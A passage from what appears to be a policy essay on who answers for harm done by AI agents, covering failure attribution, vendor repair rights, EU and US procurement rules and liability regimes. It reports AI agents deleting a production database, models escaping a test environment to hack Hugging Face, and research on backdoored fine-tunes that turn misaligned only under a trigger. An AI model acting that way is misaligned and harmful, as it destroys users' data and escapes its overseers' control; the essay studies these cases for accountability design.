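Railway's software had worked as designed. Its dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but its API did not. In a help forum thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained this difference to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did, and said the documentation described the deletion as permanent. Within days of Crane's post spreading, Railway gave API deletions the same 48-hour window. In *Changelog #0288* (2026), the company says it made the change because an agent had deleted a production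 database.

If the law had made Cursor the accountable operator, Cursor could have blocked the command or asked for approval, but it couldn't have made deletions through Railway's API reversible. Railway made that correction, but under that law it would have had no special duty to do so. The correction also didn't change the agent's behaviour, so the same agent with a similar token could still wipe a database at another hosting company that deletes data immediately.

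Nobody can press a stop button within nine seconds, so for actions that can't be reversed, the operator has to limit in advance what the agent can reach. Crane similarly argues that written instructions to a model are only advice, and that the token system and the API have to enforce the limits. For the refund agent, this means using a token that the payment company won't honour above $100, rather than relying on an instruction to refund no more than that.

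Later in the year, on 20 October, an attacker got into Railway's systems and went on to decrypt customers' variables from up to 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000 (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026, *Incident Report*). Variables are settings that a program reads as it runs, and they often include passwords and keys. Railway's engineers learned of the intruder six and a half hours after the first break-in. An integrator that kept its payment key there could replace the key once it knew, but it could hardly have found out before Railway told it, because its own logs might have shown nothing wrong.

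### Finding the step that went wrong

The PocketOS deletion was easy to trace because one command did all the damage. In many other failures, a small early mistake leads to a wrong result only after a dozen steps that look reasonable. Researchers have begun to measure how well anyone can trace such failures, mostly in multi-agent systems, where several agents divide a job.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for tracing task failures to their source. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems that had tried to answer research questions using tools such as web browsers. Three experts marked the agent and step responsible for each failure.

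They call a step a "decisive error" if the original run failed but would have succeeded had somebody corrected that step and the later steps followed from the correction. If several steps qualify, they hold the earliest one responsible.

The experts took about 84 hours to apply the definition, or 27 minutes per failure, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels. Language models were quicker but often wrong. Their highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. On logs from the one hand-built system in the set, no method found the right step more than 9% of the time.

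Newer models do considerably better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models released this year on Who&When logs. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a second benchmark of 220 failures from three systems, with full records of what each agent received and produced.

| Test | Right agent | Right step |
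|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best results of 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5, short logs (about 9 steps) | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5, long logs (about 29 steps) | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Chen and colleagues, outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues, full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, full records and re-runs | 66.7% | 33.3% |

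Judging by the percentages, the figures for Opus 5 probably come from only 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so a single long log moves the score by almost four points. The improvement since 2025 is too large to be chance, but chance could easily explain the ranking of the newest models. Better methods improve accuracy a little more. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, first map how information passed from step to step, then ask a model whether correcting each suspect step would have saved the run. This method beat the previous best step accuracy by 3.45 points on the long logs and 4.40 on the short ones.

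Good records help more than clever methods in finding the cause of a failure. When Chen and colleagues hid only the agents' inputs, step accuracy fell from 30% to 19%. They also judged that in at least 21% of the Who&When failures, a developer couldn't reliably find the cause from outputs alone. This favours the integrator as operator, because the messages between the model and the tools pass through its code and it can keep them all. A shop that has only the finished emails would face the same conditions as in Chen and colleagues' worst test. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the existing gaps in knowledge between the model's provider, the system's provider and the deployer. The records are therefore unlikely to reach the shop unless the integrator sends them.

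The integrator could also run the diagnosis without help from its model vendor. Zheng and colleagues found that small, freely downloadable models often contain better information about a failure than their answers show. On the short logs, one such model named the right step at most 14% of the time when asked, while a simple statistical test on its internal activity identified it 48% of the time. The integrator can't look inside the rented model that runs the refunds, but it can use a different model to read the logs.

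Even with a correct answer on these benchmarks, the integrator would not know which company to call. In the systems that Zhang and colleagues generated automatically, every agent ran on the same model, GPT-4o. Naming the agent that made the mistake therefore identifies a role in the team, such as browsing the web, but not whether the model, its instructions or a fine-tune was the cause. To find out, the integrator could rerun the failed complaint without the fine-tune, if its supplier allows that, and then with another model. The results would be suggestive at best, since a model may answer the same complaint differently each time.

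The two benchmarks also assign blame differently. Zhang and colleagues blame the earliest decisive error. Chen and colleagues forgive an early mistake if a later part of the system was supposed to catch it, and blame the part that missed it. In the case of the two customers who share a name, the search that returned both records is a strong candidate for blame under Zhang and colleagues' rule. Chen and colleagues' rule would instead blame the integrator's code if it was supposed to check outgoing emails. Their rule is more useful for repair, because it identifies something the integrator can change. It would be unfair for dividing the cost between companies, since a supplier could sell a carelessly made tool and leave the blame with whoever had promised to check it.

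Automatic diagnosis is accurate enough to give an operator a shortlist and save an engineer much of those 27 minutes, but not to prove to a vendor that the fault is in the vendor's part. The refund agent's runs are short and most of its tools are ordinary programs, so the integrator should get better results than the long-log figures, though half the answers on short logs were still wrong.

### Corrections with side effects

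Even when a fault is traced to the fine-tune, the supplier may not be able to fix it safely, because a narrow change in the training examples can have wide effects on how the model behaves.

The best-known demonstration is *Emergent Misalignment*, by Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the reply contained a security weakness that it didn't mention. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to coding. On eight that they had selected, it gave harmful or hostile answers, such as praise for AI ruling over humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none.

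In a further test, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class, and the wider effect disappeared. The code was as weak as before, so it can't have been the only cause. The hidden intention to harm the user seems to have mattered. In another test, the model learned to write insecure code only when a particular marker appeared in the request. It then gave bad answers to other questions only when the marker was present, so anyone who tested the model without it would have found almost nothing wrong.

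A retail specialist is unlikely to train a model on sabotage, so a study of training on harmless data is closer to the refund agent's case. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a popular set of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests it complied with rose from about 5% to more than 30%. Newer models may hold up better, but the same kind of risk applies to them. Training a model to be more obliging about refunds could also make it more likely to comply with a fraudster's requests.

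The integrator should therefore treat a corrected fine-tune as a new part. Suppose the specialist retrains the model to leave the full customer record out of its emails. The integrator needs to test that change and repeat its old tests of how the model handles refund limits, approvals and suspicious requests, even though the specialist did not mean to change that behavior.

A few clean runs are weak evidence that a leak has been fixed. If the leak happens in one of every fifty complaints of a certain kind, twenty test runs will all come out clean about two times in three (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67), even if nobody has corrected anything. To bring that chance below 5%, the integrator needs about 149 clean runs. That is easy to do for a $60 refund in a test account, but impossible for a failure that needs a rare combination of customer, shop and tool that nobody has thought to try.

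### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo writes its robotaxis' driving software, runs the fleet and manages the remote staff who help the cars, so it doesn't have to ask a model vendor for a repair. If divided control were the main obstacle to fixing an automated system, Waymo should find repairs easy.

In September 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a school bus that had stopped to let children off. NHTSA, the federal safety regulator, opened an investigation in October. In Austin, Texas, the school district's bus cameras had recorded 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. Waymo changed its software and told NHTSA that all 3,067 affected vehicles had the new version by 17 November, about two months after the video. It filed a formal recall in December, although no car had to be taken to a garage.

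Waymo took two months from public notice to change every car, which is fast for the motor industry. A carmaker that recalls a faulty part can wait years for owners to bring their cars in. Waymo could find the cause in its own data, change its own code and send the update to the whole fleet over the air.

Yet the Austin district reported at least five violations in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, and more after the recall. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry. Full control let Waymo release a correction quickly, but the correction didn't stop the violations.

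The district's cameras were essential to finding this out. Waymo has sensors all over its cars, but a system that fails to treat a bus as a reason to stop may also fail to record passing the bus as a mistake. The refund agent has the same weakness. If its model wrongly classifies an email as fine, a log that relies on that classification will also record the email as fine. The integrator needs outside reports, which means giving customers and shops an easy way to complain and counting the complaints after each repair.

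Anthropic had a similar experience on a much smaller scale with an agent built on its own model. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that the company put Claude in charge of an office vending machine, and it lost money by selling metal cubes below cost and giving discounts to anyone who asked. Months later Anthropic tried again with better models and closer oversight, including a second agent as "CEO", and the results in its own offices improved substantially. But the improvement depended on who the customers were. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

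An integrator should expect that a correction that works on one shop's complaints may fail in a shop with different products or more inventive customers. Releasing it to twenty shops first, and to the rest a week later, would limit the damage from a bad repair. But the other shops would keep the known fault for that week, so a fault that leaks bank details calls for a temporary block everywhere in the meantime.

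### Correct, contain or switch off

The integrator can fully correct faults in how it joined the parts, such as a missing check, an instruction that leaves out an important case, a permission that is too broad or a poor choice of tool. The leak between two customers with the same name is one of these faults, and it is one of the easiest to repair, even though it looked like the hardest kind of case. The integrator can block any email that draws on more than one customer's record.

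The integrator can only contain faults inside the model, the fine-tune, a vendor's tool or the host until the supplier corrects them, and whether it can insist on a correction depends on its contracts. Containment works better when a program can recognise the harmful action. Ordinary code can block a refund above $100, a deletion or a payment to a new account, whatever the model writes, but it can't tell that a refund is for a kettle that isn't really broken. If the model judges damage badly, the integrator can lower the refund limit and ask for more photographs, but some wrong refunds will still get through and some honest customers will have to wait.

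Human approval falls between the two. IMDA's group suggested matching human involvement to the risk, so that people authorise significant decisions and routine tasks go through unless something looks unusual. This is sensible, but it hands part of the agent's work back to the shopkeeper. The group accepted that meaningful human review gets harder to maintain as agents become faster and more complex.

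If the integrator can neither correct nor contain a fault, it has to switch off the agent, or the part of it that does the harm. If a shop's agent handles thirty complaints a day and each would take a person six minutes, switching it off adds three hours of work a day. The shop will cope if it still has an employee who knows the refund policy, but if it cut that job when it bought the agent, customers who had no say in the purchase may wait for days.

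What happened to PocketOS's customers gives some idea of the worst case. Crane describes people arriving at rental firms to collect cars when the firms had no record of who they were. He spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. An orderly shutdown would be milder, because these firms had lost their data as well as their software. But they depended on one supplier much as a shop may come to depend on its refund agent.

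Stopping the agent carelessly can also do harm. If the integrator cuts it off after it has paid a customer but before it has recorded the refund, it may pay her again when it restarts. Engineers have to build safeguards against this in advance. A safe stop lets each complaint reach a known point and leaves the shop a list of unfinished ones. The integrator can also give every refund a unique reference, so that the payment company rejects a second attempt.

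Operators will often be reluctant to switch their systems off, because they lose income and their customers complain. The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses, until it had fixed the problem. Waymo declined. Whether or not that was the right decision, Waymo had a financial interest in it because it earned money from the cars.

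It would be better to agree in advance that an operator that knows of a serious fault it can't correct should keep the affected function running only if it can point to a specific check that contains the fault and records showing that the check works. For the refund agent, blocking emails that contain two customers' details would meet that standard within an hour or so. If the integrator has only added an instruction asking the model to be more careful, it should turn off the agent's email until it has a check that meets the standard.

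## What the operator can demand from its vendors

If the refund agent's fault is in the rented model, only the model developer can correct it. The integrator can add checks or switch the agent off, but it needs a right to the developer's help, under a contract or the law, to get the model repaired.

Six rights would cover most of what the integrator needs. The table compares these rights with what a business gets if it signs up for Claude without negotiating, under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and the retirement schedule in its *Model deprecations*.

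| Right | What the integrator would use it for | Anthropic's standard terms |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of incidents | Pausing the agent before a known fault reaches more customers | "Reasonable efforts" to announce a suspension; no general promise to report faults in a model's behaviour |
| Logs and test results | Finding out which part failed | The customer's own requests and replies, and a record of its usage by model |
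| Deadline for repair | Telling shops when the agent will be safe to use again | None |
| Fixed versions | Knowing that the model in use is the one it tested | Named versions until they retire |
| Warning before withdrawal | Testing a replacement in time | At least 60 days for publicly released models |
| Help in moving to another supplier | Leaving a vendor that won't correct a fault | A recommended replacement, which is always another Claude model |

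The missing deadline for repairs is the most serious gap. Either side may end the contract if the other commits a material breach and doesn't fix it within 30 days, but a model that approves refunds for undamaged kettles probably doesn't breach the contract. Anthropic supplies its models "as is", doesn't promise that their answers are accurate, and leaves the customer to decide whether the answers suit its purpose.

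In the EU, data-protection law partly fills the gap on incidents by requiring a supplier that processes personal data for a customer to tell the customer about a data breach without undue delay. This would cover someone copying the shop's complaints from the vendor's servers without permission, but not a discovery that the model tends to ignore spending limits.

### Sixty days, or fourteen

Anthropic used to give longer notice before retiring a model. An older copy of its *Model Deprecations* promised at least six months. The current page's history shows about six months' notice for the retirements announced in January and June 2025, and about two months for every one announced since December 2025. For example, Anthropic announced on 23 November 2026 that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, 60 days later.

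Two months is tight for the refund agent because its fine-tune works only on the retiring model. If the retail specialist needs five weeks to train a new fine-tune, the integrator has 25 days left to rerun its tests, try the new version in twenty shops and release it to the rest.

An integrator that rents the same model through a cloud company may have less time to prepare for its retirement. Amazon sets its own retirement dates for models on Bedrock, as Google does for the version of Claude it manages, and Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* say that Anthropic isn't responsible for changes those companies make. DigitalOcean, which also rents out models, first emails its customers 14 days before a model retires. If the replacement took five weeks to fine-tune, the refund agent would be out of service for three weeks.

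A model may change while it remains available. Anthropic describes a "legacy" model as one that no longer receives updates, so active models might still receive them. In its services agreement as of mid-2025, OpenAI promised an email if an update materially reduced what the service could do. A small change in how the model interprets "damaged" might not meet that threshold but could still cost a shop money.

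None of these periods protects the integrator from a sudden stop. Anthropic must give 30 days' notice to end a contract for its own convenience, but it can suspend the service because of an attack, a suspected breach of its usage rules, a material rise in the cost of supplying the service, or a cutoff by one of its own vendors. It accepts no liability for what a suspension costs the customer. According to the website AI Hackers, Windsurf, which sells a coding tool, as Anthropic does, lost nearly all its direct access to Claude 3.x models in June 2025 with less than a week's notice.

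The shops are a step further from the source of these changes. Make, a platform for automating business tasks, told its customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that anything they had built on two Claude models would fail after that date. It named replacements, but customers had to make the switch themselves.

Big customers can get better terms. Anthropic's standard contract allows changes that both sides sign, and its version for US government buyers differs on matters such as which laws the customer must obey. A company that rents models for a few hundred shops is unlikely to get the same treatment.

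### What European law adds

Article 25(4) of the EU's AI Act gives some integrators a legal claim to help from their vendors. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with each company that supplies a tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act, based on "the generally acknowledged state of the art".

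Article 25(4) doesn't mention repair, but it can reasonably be read to cover it. Under Article 20, a provider whose high-risk system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. If the fault is in a rented model, the provider can't correct it without the developer. The developer can reasonably reply that the provider can always comply by withdrawing the system, which needs nobody's help. It can also reply that if no one knows how to remove the fault reliably, the state of the art doesn't include removing it. Article 25(4) sets no deadline or price that would settle the argument, so the integrator still has to negotiate.

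The paragraph exempts suppliers that publish their work under a free and open-source licence, unless that work is a general-purpose AI model. A volunteer who wrote the agent's search tool and gave it away would owe the integrator nothing. The exemption is fair because few people would publish free software if every download came with a duty to support it. A company that publishes an open general-purpose model isn't exempt, though it is hard to see how it could sign an agreement with everyone who downloads the model.

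Article 25(4) doesn't help with the refund agent, which isn't high-risk, and like the Act's other high-risk duties, it doesn't apply yet. Article 53 is more useful for now. It requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give integrators documentation of what the model can and can't do, whatever the integrators are building. Most open models are exempt from this duty, unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Documentation might help the integrator find a fault, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that disclosure duties don't adequately deal with responsibility split among so many companies.

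The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, goes much further. A bank that outsources its technology remains fully responsible for meeting its legal duties, so the law also specifies what the bank must get from its suppliers.

Suppose a bank hires the integrator to run an agent that handles disputed card payments. Their contract must include help from the integrator when an incident affects the service, either free or at a price they agreed beforehand. It must also include minimum notice periods for ending the contract. If the agent supports a critical or important function, the contract needs several more terms:

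- performance targets precise enough for the bank to monitor the service and have problems corrected "without undue delay";
- notice of any development that could materially affect the service;
- rights to inspect and audit the supplier;
- a transition period in which the supplier keeps the service running while the bank moves elsewhere.

This is close to the list of rights an accountable operator needs, including something like a right to repair. DORA also puts the technology suppliers that matter most to European finance under direct supervision, so the bank isn't the only one checking on them. Reed and colleagues want regulators in general to have authority over AI suppliers, because the companies that adapt models for particular uses are often smaller and less technically capable than the developers.

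The integrator, which sits between the bank and the model developer, is the weak point. The bank can insist on these terms because the integrator wants its business and the law requires them. The integrator then has to get matching promises from a model developer that may care little about keeping it as a customer. If it can't, it has promised the bank a prompt correction that depends on a developer that hasn't made the same promise.

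### Washington as a customer

The US government has met the same problem when buying AI. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, spent much of 2026 writing a contract clause on AI. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), made the main contractor responsible for its AI suppliers' compliance. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* pointed out that most of those suppliers have standard terms that "cannot be negotiated", so a contractor would have to get the supplier to comply or stop using its system. Contractors also typically can't see a supplier's training data or development process, according to Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause*.

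A June draft tried to cover the suppliers themselves by dividing them into four roles, each with its own duties, and passing those duties down to companies that had no contract with the government (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). Some of these companies might not know they were supporting a federal contract, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*.

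After receiving more than 75 comments, GSA relaxed the clause. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the main contractor is still responsible for carrying out the clause but now only has to use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. The duties pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data and, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), also design, develop, deploy or operate the AI.

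The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. It is a "class deviation", a policy that GSA can use at once and that will last until GSA withdraws it or replaces it through formal rulemaking. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that some commenters on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

The clause gives an agency using an AI agent several of the rights missing from ordinary terms. The contractor must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. If it identifies a change that materially weakens the model's safeguards or makes its answers less accurate, it has seven calendar days to report the change. The government can also run its own automated tests.

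*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private buyers copy another part of the clause. Before a contractor replaces a model, it must make reasonable efforts to offer the old and new models side by side, for at least 30 days if the change is major and 15 if it is minor. A buyer who receives only notice knows when a model will disappear, but not whether its replacement can do the job. Zava also advises buyers to keep their own set of test cases. OpenAI had scheduled its testing service, Evals, to shut down on 30 November, the same day Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5. An integrator that ran its tests on Evals and its agent on Sonnet would have had to replace both at once.

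The overlap is much weaker when the contractor doesn't control the model. If another company retires the model, the contractor has to tell the agency within five business days of finding out and use best efforts to provide the successor once it is available. With 60 days' notice from Anthropic, the agency would still have more than seven weeks before the model is retired, but with 14 days' notice from a host like DigitalOcean, it might have only one week.

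The clause overrides conflicting commercial terms, but a model vendor that never agreed to it owes the contractor only what the contract between them requires. Even the federal government, an enormous customer, has settled for "reasonable efforts" and "best efforts" where a contractor depends on someone else, so a small integrator won't get firmer promises just by asking.

### When the vendor can't do what the customer wants

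Some requests are hard for any vendor to meet, even if the integrator has more bargaining power. Suppose the integrator finds that the model is too generous about damaged goods. The developer could train it to be more sceptical, but 999 other integrators use the same model. One of them may run a complaints service for a hospital, where a more suspicious model would be worse. Even a narrow correction can have side effects in unrelated tasks.

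The developer could instead keep a separate corrected version for the integrator, but this would be far too expensive if a thousand integrators each had a right to their own. Anthropic says it retires old models because the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in proportion to the number it serves.

A right to repair should therefore allow the vendor some choice of remedy. For a serious fault, the vendor could correct the model for everyone, add a filter for the affected integrator, or promptly say that it can do neither. The last answer is still useful because the integrator can then stop waiting and switch to another model. A vendor can realistically be held to a short deadline for answering, even when it can't correct the model that quickly.

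Some of the six rights also conflict. An integrator that insists on a fixed version doesn't receive corrections to it. If the developer discovers that the model can be tricked into paying refunds to strangers, 60 days' notice of withdrawal would keep it running for two months. The integrator needs its version to stay fixed when the vendor makes ordinary improvements, but it also needs fast notice of urgent faults and the option of moving to the corrected version early. The vendor should be free to withdraw a version at once if leaving it in use would be more dangerous than stopping the agents that depend on it.

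Models with downloadable weights, the numbers that training produces, raise the opposite problem, because nobody can withdraw copies that have already been downloaded. The integrator can run its copy for as long as it likes, even after the developer retires the model. But if the developer later finds a serious fault, it can only publish a corrected version and hope that people install it. It may have no list of the companies using the old one.

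This was one of the disputes over the GSA clause. PSC (2026), a trade group for government contractors, said that passing duties down to the developers of such models was unworkable. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI. An Nvidia executive argued that duties should follow the data rather than whoever made the model.

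The final clause largely adopts that approach. A developer that publishes a model but never handles government data isn't a subcontractor under the clause's definition, so the contractor running the model is responsible for it. The contractor doesn't have to pass the clause's rules on foreign control down to a "fully open" model, whose code and training data are public as well as its weights, but this exception doesn't cover a model whose weights alone are public.

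It seems right to make the integrator responsible when it has its own copy of the weights, because it can then retrain the model, examine its internal activity and keep an old version as long as it needs. It has fewer promises from the developer but is more able to repair the model itself, provided it employs people who know how.

### Vendor rights as an entry requirement

A law could let a company become an accountable operator only if it already has these rights. This would exclude companies like the brake-light maker that could qualify under the 2019 model act. It would also pressure vendors to grant the rights. Integrators would need repair and notice rights before they could sell an agent, so a developer that refused to grant them would lose customers to one that agreed.

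That pressure depends on competition between vendors, and three of them supply the models for nearly all widely used agents. If all three refused to grant the rights, only companies that build their own models could qualify, chiefly the vendors themselves, and a rule meant to make integrators more responsible would remove them from the market. Even if the vendors agreed, they could charge a small integrator more than it could afford or offer the rights only to customers that didn't compete with them. Windsurf's loss of access shows how vulnerable such a company can be to its vendors.

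The company would be better judged by what it can do than by which contracts it has signed. For each part it can't correct, it could show that it has a supplier that has promised to help, its own copy of the part and the staff to change it, or a tested substitute. For the refund agent, a substitute might be a second model with its own fine-tune, ready to take over within a day. This would roughly double the integrator's bill for fine-tuning and testing. A company with hundreds of shops could absorb the cost, but it could put one with five out of business. Very small integrators could share the cost by using a larger company as their operator.

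The law should guarantee some rights so that operators don't have to bargain for them. Lawmakers could reasonably require every company that sells access to a model for use in agents to send its customers incident reports, keep an old model running alongside its successor for 30 days, and respond promptly to any report of a serious fault. The first two cost a vendor about the same however many customers it has. Individual corrections and audits cost more with each customer, and vendors would have to hire people to handle them. Those are better left to contracts, except in fields such as banking where a failure could do great damage.

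A vendor should also have to offer the required terms to every qualified operator on the same conditions. Otherwise, a developer that sells its own refund agent could keep a competing integrator from qualifying by refusing to sign.

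## Who pays the victim and who bears the cost in the end

Someone harmed by an AI agent needs compensation, not just a vendor's promise to correct its model. She may need the money long before the companies behind the agent agree on whose part failed. A first-payer rule names one party that must pay her at once and can then seek reimbursement from others who contributed to the harm.

Whether the victim gets her money depends largely on who has to pay her first. The rules on recourse determine which companies lose money when an agent does harm, and so which have a reason to prevent it. A law could choose the right first payer but set the wrong rules on recourse, or the reverse.

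### The bill for a midnight break-in

The IMDA working group's hypothetical case of Alice's assistant shows what such a rule would change. Company Y, which supplied her agent, would face claims from the hacked cloud company and from people whose documents the agent exposed. The group gave no figures for the losses, so suppose the break-in costs the cloud company $200,000 and identity thieves take $3,000 from each of twenty people, for a total of $260,000.

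Under negligence law, those twenty people would struggle to recover anything. The group noted that a duty of care to them could amount to a duty to the whole world. The victims would also have difficulty showing that the harm was foreseeable. The group thought hacking a server was arguably an abnormal escalation for an assistant that handles daily errands, although some members replied that everyone in the industry knows agents do unexpected things. The expert evidence alone could cost each victim more than $3,000.

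If the law named Company Y as first payer, the claim would go like this:

1. The victims show that Company Y's agent caused their losses. They don't have to show that anyone was careless.
2. Company Y pays them, with a deduction for any victim who was partly to blame. The cloud company had industry-standard security, so it would probably receive the full amount.
3. Company Y looks for others who contributed. The model developer may have known that its model sometimes ignored instructions to ask for approval, and kept quiet about it. The maker of the browser tool may have failed to block a website that was known to be harmful.
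4. Company Y recovers whatever it can prove they owe and bears the rest.

Company Y could end up bearing the whole $260,000. It can normally seek recourse only against those who were themselves liable to the victims, and if no company was careless, there may be no one else to pursue. That outcome is defensible because Company Y chose to sell an agent that could act this way and earned money from it. But a company that takes on the role of accountable operator should know that it may recover nothing.

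Company Y should not be able to make Alice, its customer, reimburse it for what it pays the victims. Its terms of use make users responsible for whatever the agent does, including anything unexpected, so a first-payer law would have to override terms like these.

### Why the group divided

The Singapore group disagreed about whether strict liability suits agents. Supporters thought it would compensate victims effectively and leave the technical arguments to the companies. They also expected companies to narrow what their agents do and build better safeguards.

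Other members feared open-ended liability. Courts have traditionally reserved strict liability for dangerous activities and defective products, where the range of possible harm is fairly clear, while harm from an agent can spread widely and unpredictably. Some members found *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case from 1868, a useful comparison. Water from a burst reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine, and the mine's owner could recover damages without proving negligence. Others were wary of treating agents as dangerous things.

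The critics also raised moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else will pay. Alice might stop supervising her agent, and a company that tested its product thoroughly would be as liable as one that didn't. The point about testing seems overstated, since a company that tests well should have fewer victims to pay. The point about users is fairer, but a law can let the first payer recover the money from a user who was seriously careless.

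The group suggested that one company pay the compensation up front so that strict liability would work faster. In the basic version, victims could claim from any of several companies, such as the model developer, the system provider and the deployer, which would then divide the cost according to how much control each had. This could take a long time because the evidence is so technical. If one company pays first, victims don't have to wait while the companies divide the cost.

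Members also discussed ways to limit the liability. A law could apply it only to high-risk uses or to agents sold to consumers, cap the amount, or cover only victims within a set number of "hops" from the agent. A one-hop limit might have a perverse result in Alice's case. The cloud company would recover its $200,000 because the agent attacked it directly, while the twenty people might get nothing because the thieves were a further step away. A cap would be better, provided individuals were paid before businesses.

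The break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 resembled Alice's case. Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing* reports that two OpenAI models got out of their testing environment. Choosing a first payer would have been easy, because OpenAI had made the models, was running the test and could afford the damage. But Hugging Face had to decide for itself what to ask for. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wanted $100 million worth of computing power and complete records of what the models had done. Twenty people who have each lost $3,000 can't bargain the way a well-known company can.

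A public interest law group sued OpenAI in September, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The group wants the court to stop the agents from hacking again, and OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is still an open legal question (Kovacs, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, 2026).

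*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) proposes holding advanced AI to the strict liability that American law applies to ultrahazardous activities. That rule suits a developer testing a model's hacking skills much better than it suits a shop's refund agent.

*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that existing tort law needs only targeted changes. Courts already deal with uncertain causes in medical malpractice, where nobody may know whether better treatment would have saved the patient. Herbosch would also treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. This could help an integrator recover its losses from its fine-tuner, because American courts apply strict liability more readily to manufacturing defects than to design defects. It would help the twenty victims less, because they would still have to find out that training data was the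 problem.

### Cars, reactors and defective products

Three existing areas of law make somebody pay without proof of carelessness, but they treat the other companies involved very differently.

| | UK law on self-driving vehicles | Nuclear treaties | EU product liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the victim | The vehicle's insurer | The plant's operator | Any liable manufacturer she chooses |
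| What she must prove | The vehicle caused the accident while driving itself | The nuclear accident caused her loss | A defect caused her loss |
| Whether she can sue others | Yes | Ordinarily no | Yes |
| Whom the payer can recover from | Anyone else liable to her | A supplier whose contract expressly allows it, or a person who meant to cause the damage | Other liable companies, under national law |
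| Limit on what she can claim | A cap on property damage | Countries may set one | No overall cap |

Under the UK's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, the insurer pays when an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. Once a court, an arbitrator or a binding agreement has fixed the amount, anyone else who was liable to the victim becomes liable to the insurer to the same extent. The insurer can't use its policy to limit what it owes a third party. But if the owner made forbidden software changes or neglected a safety-critical update, the insurer can recover what it paid the third party from the owner, as far as the policy allows. This is a good answer to the Singapore group's worry about careless users, because the user's carelessness doesn't reduce what the victim gets.

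The insurer rule has been in force in Great Britain since April 2021, as Goudkamp notes. It appears untested, since Britain has not yet authorised a self-driving vehicle. Interface has nonetheless proposed something similar for agents. Specialised insurers would pay victims promptly and then claim reimbursement from the companies responsible.

Nuclear law concentrates liability much further. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for an accident however careful it was. The victim ordinarily can't sue anyone else, even the company that built the reactor. Lawyers call this "channelling". The operator must hold insurance or other financial security. Because of channelling, victims don't have to search through a long list of contractors to find whom to sue, and the contractors don't each have to insure against the same disaster.

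The nuclear approach would be a poor model for AI agents. A reactor supplier with little to fear from lawsuits still has to satisfy a regulator, which examines the design before the plant can operate. Nobody examines a retail fine-tune this way, so the risk of a claim is one of the few outside pressures on its maker.

### What the new European rules will pay for

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, comes closest to covering agents. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market on or after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including programs that customers use over the internet. Under the directive, a company that develops an agent, or sells one under its own brand, is the manufacturer.

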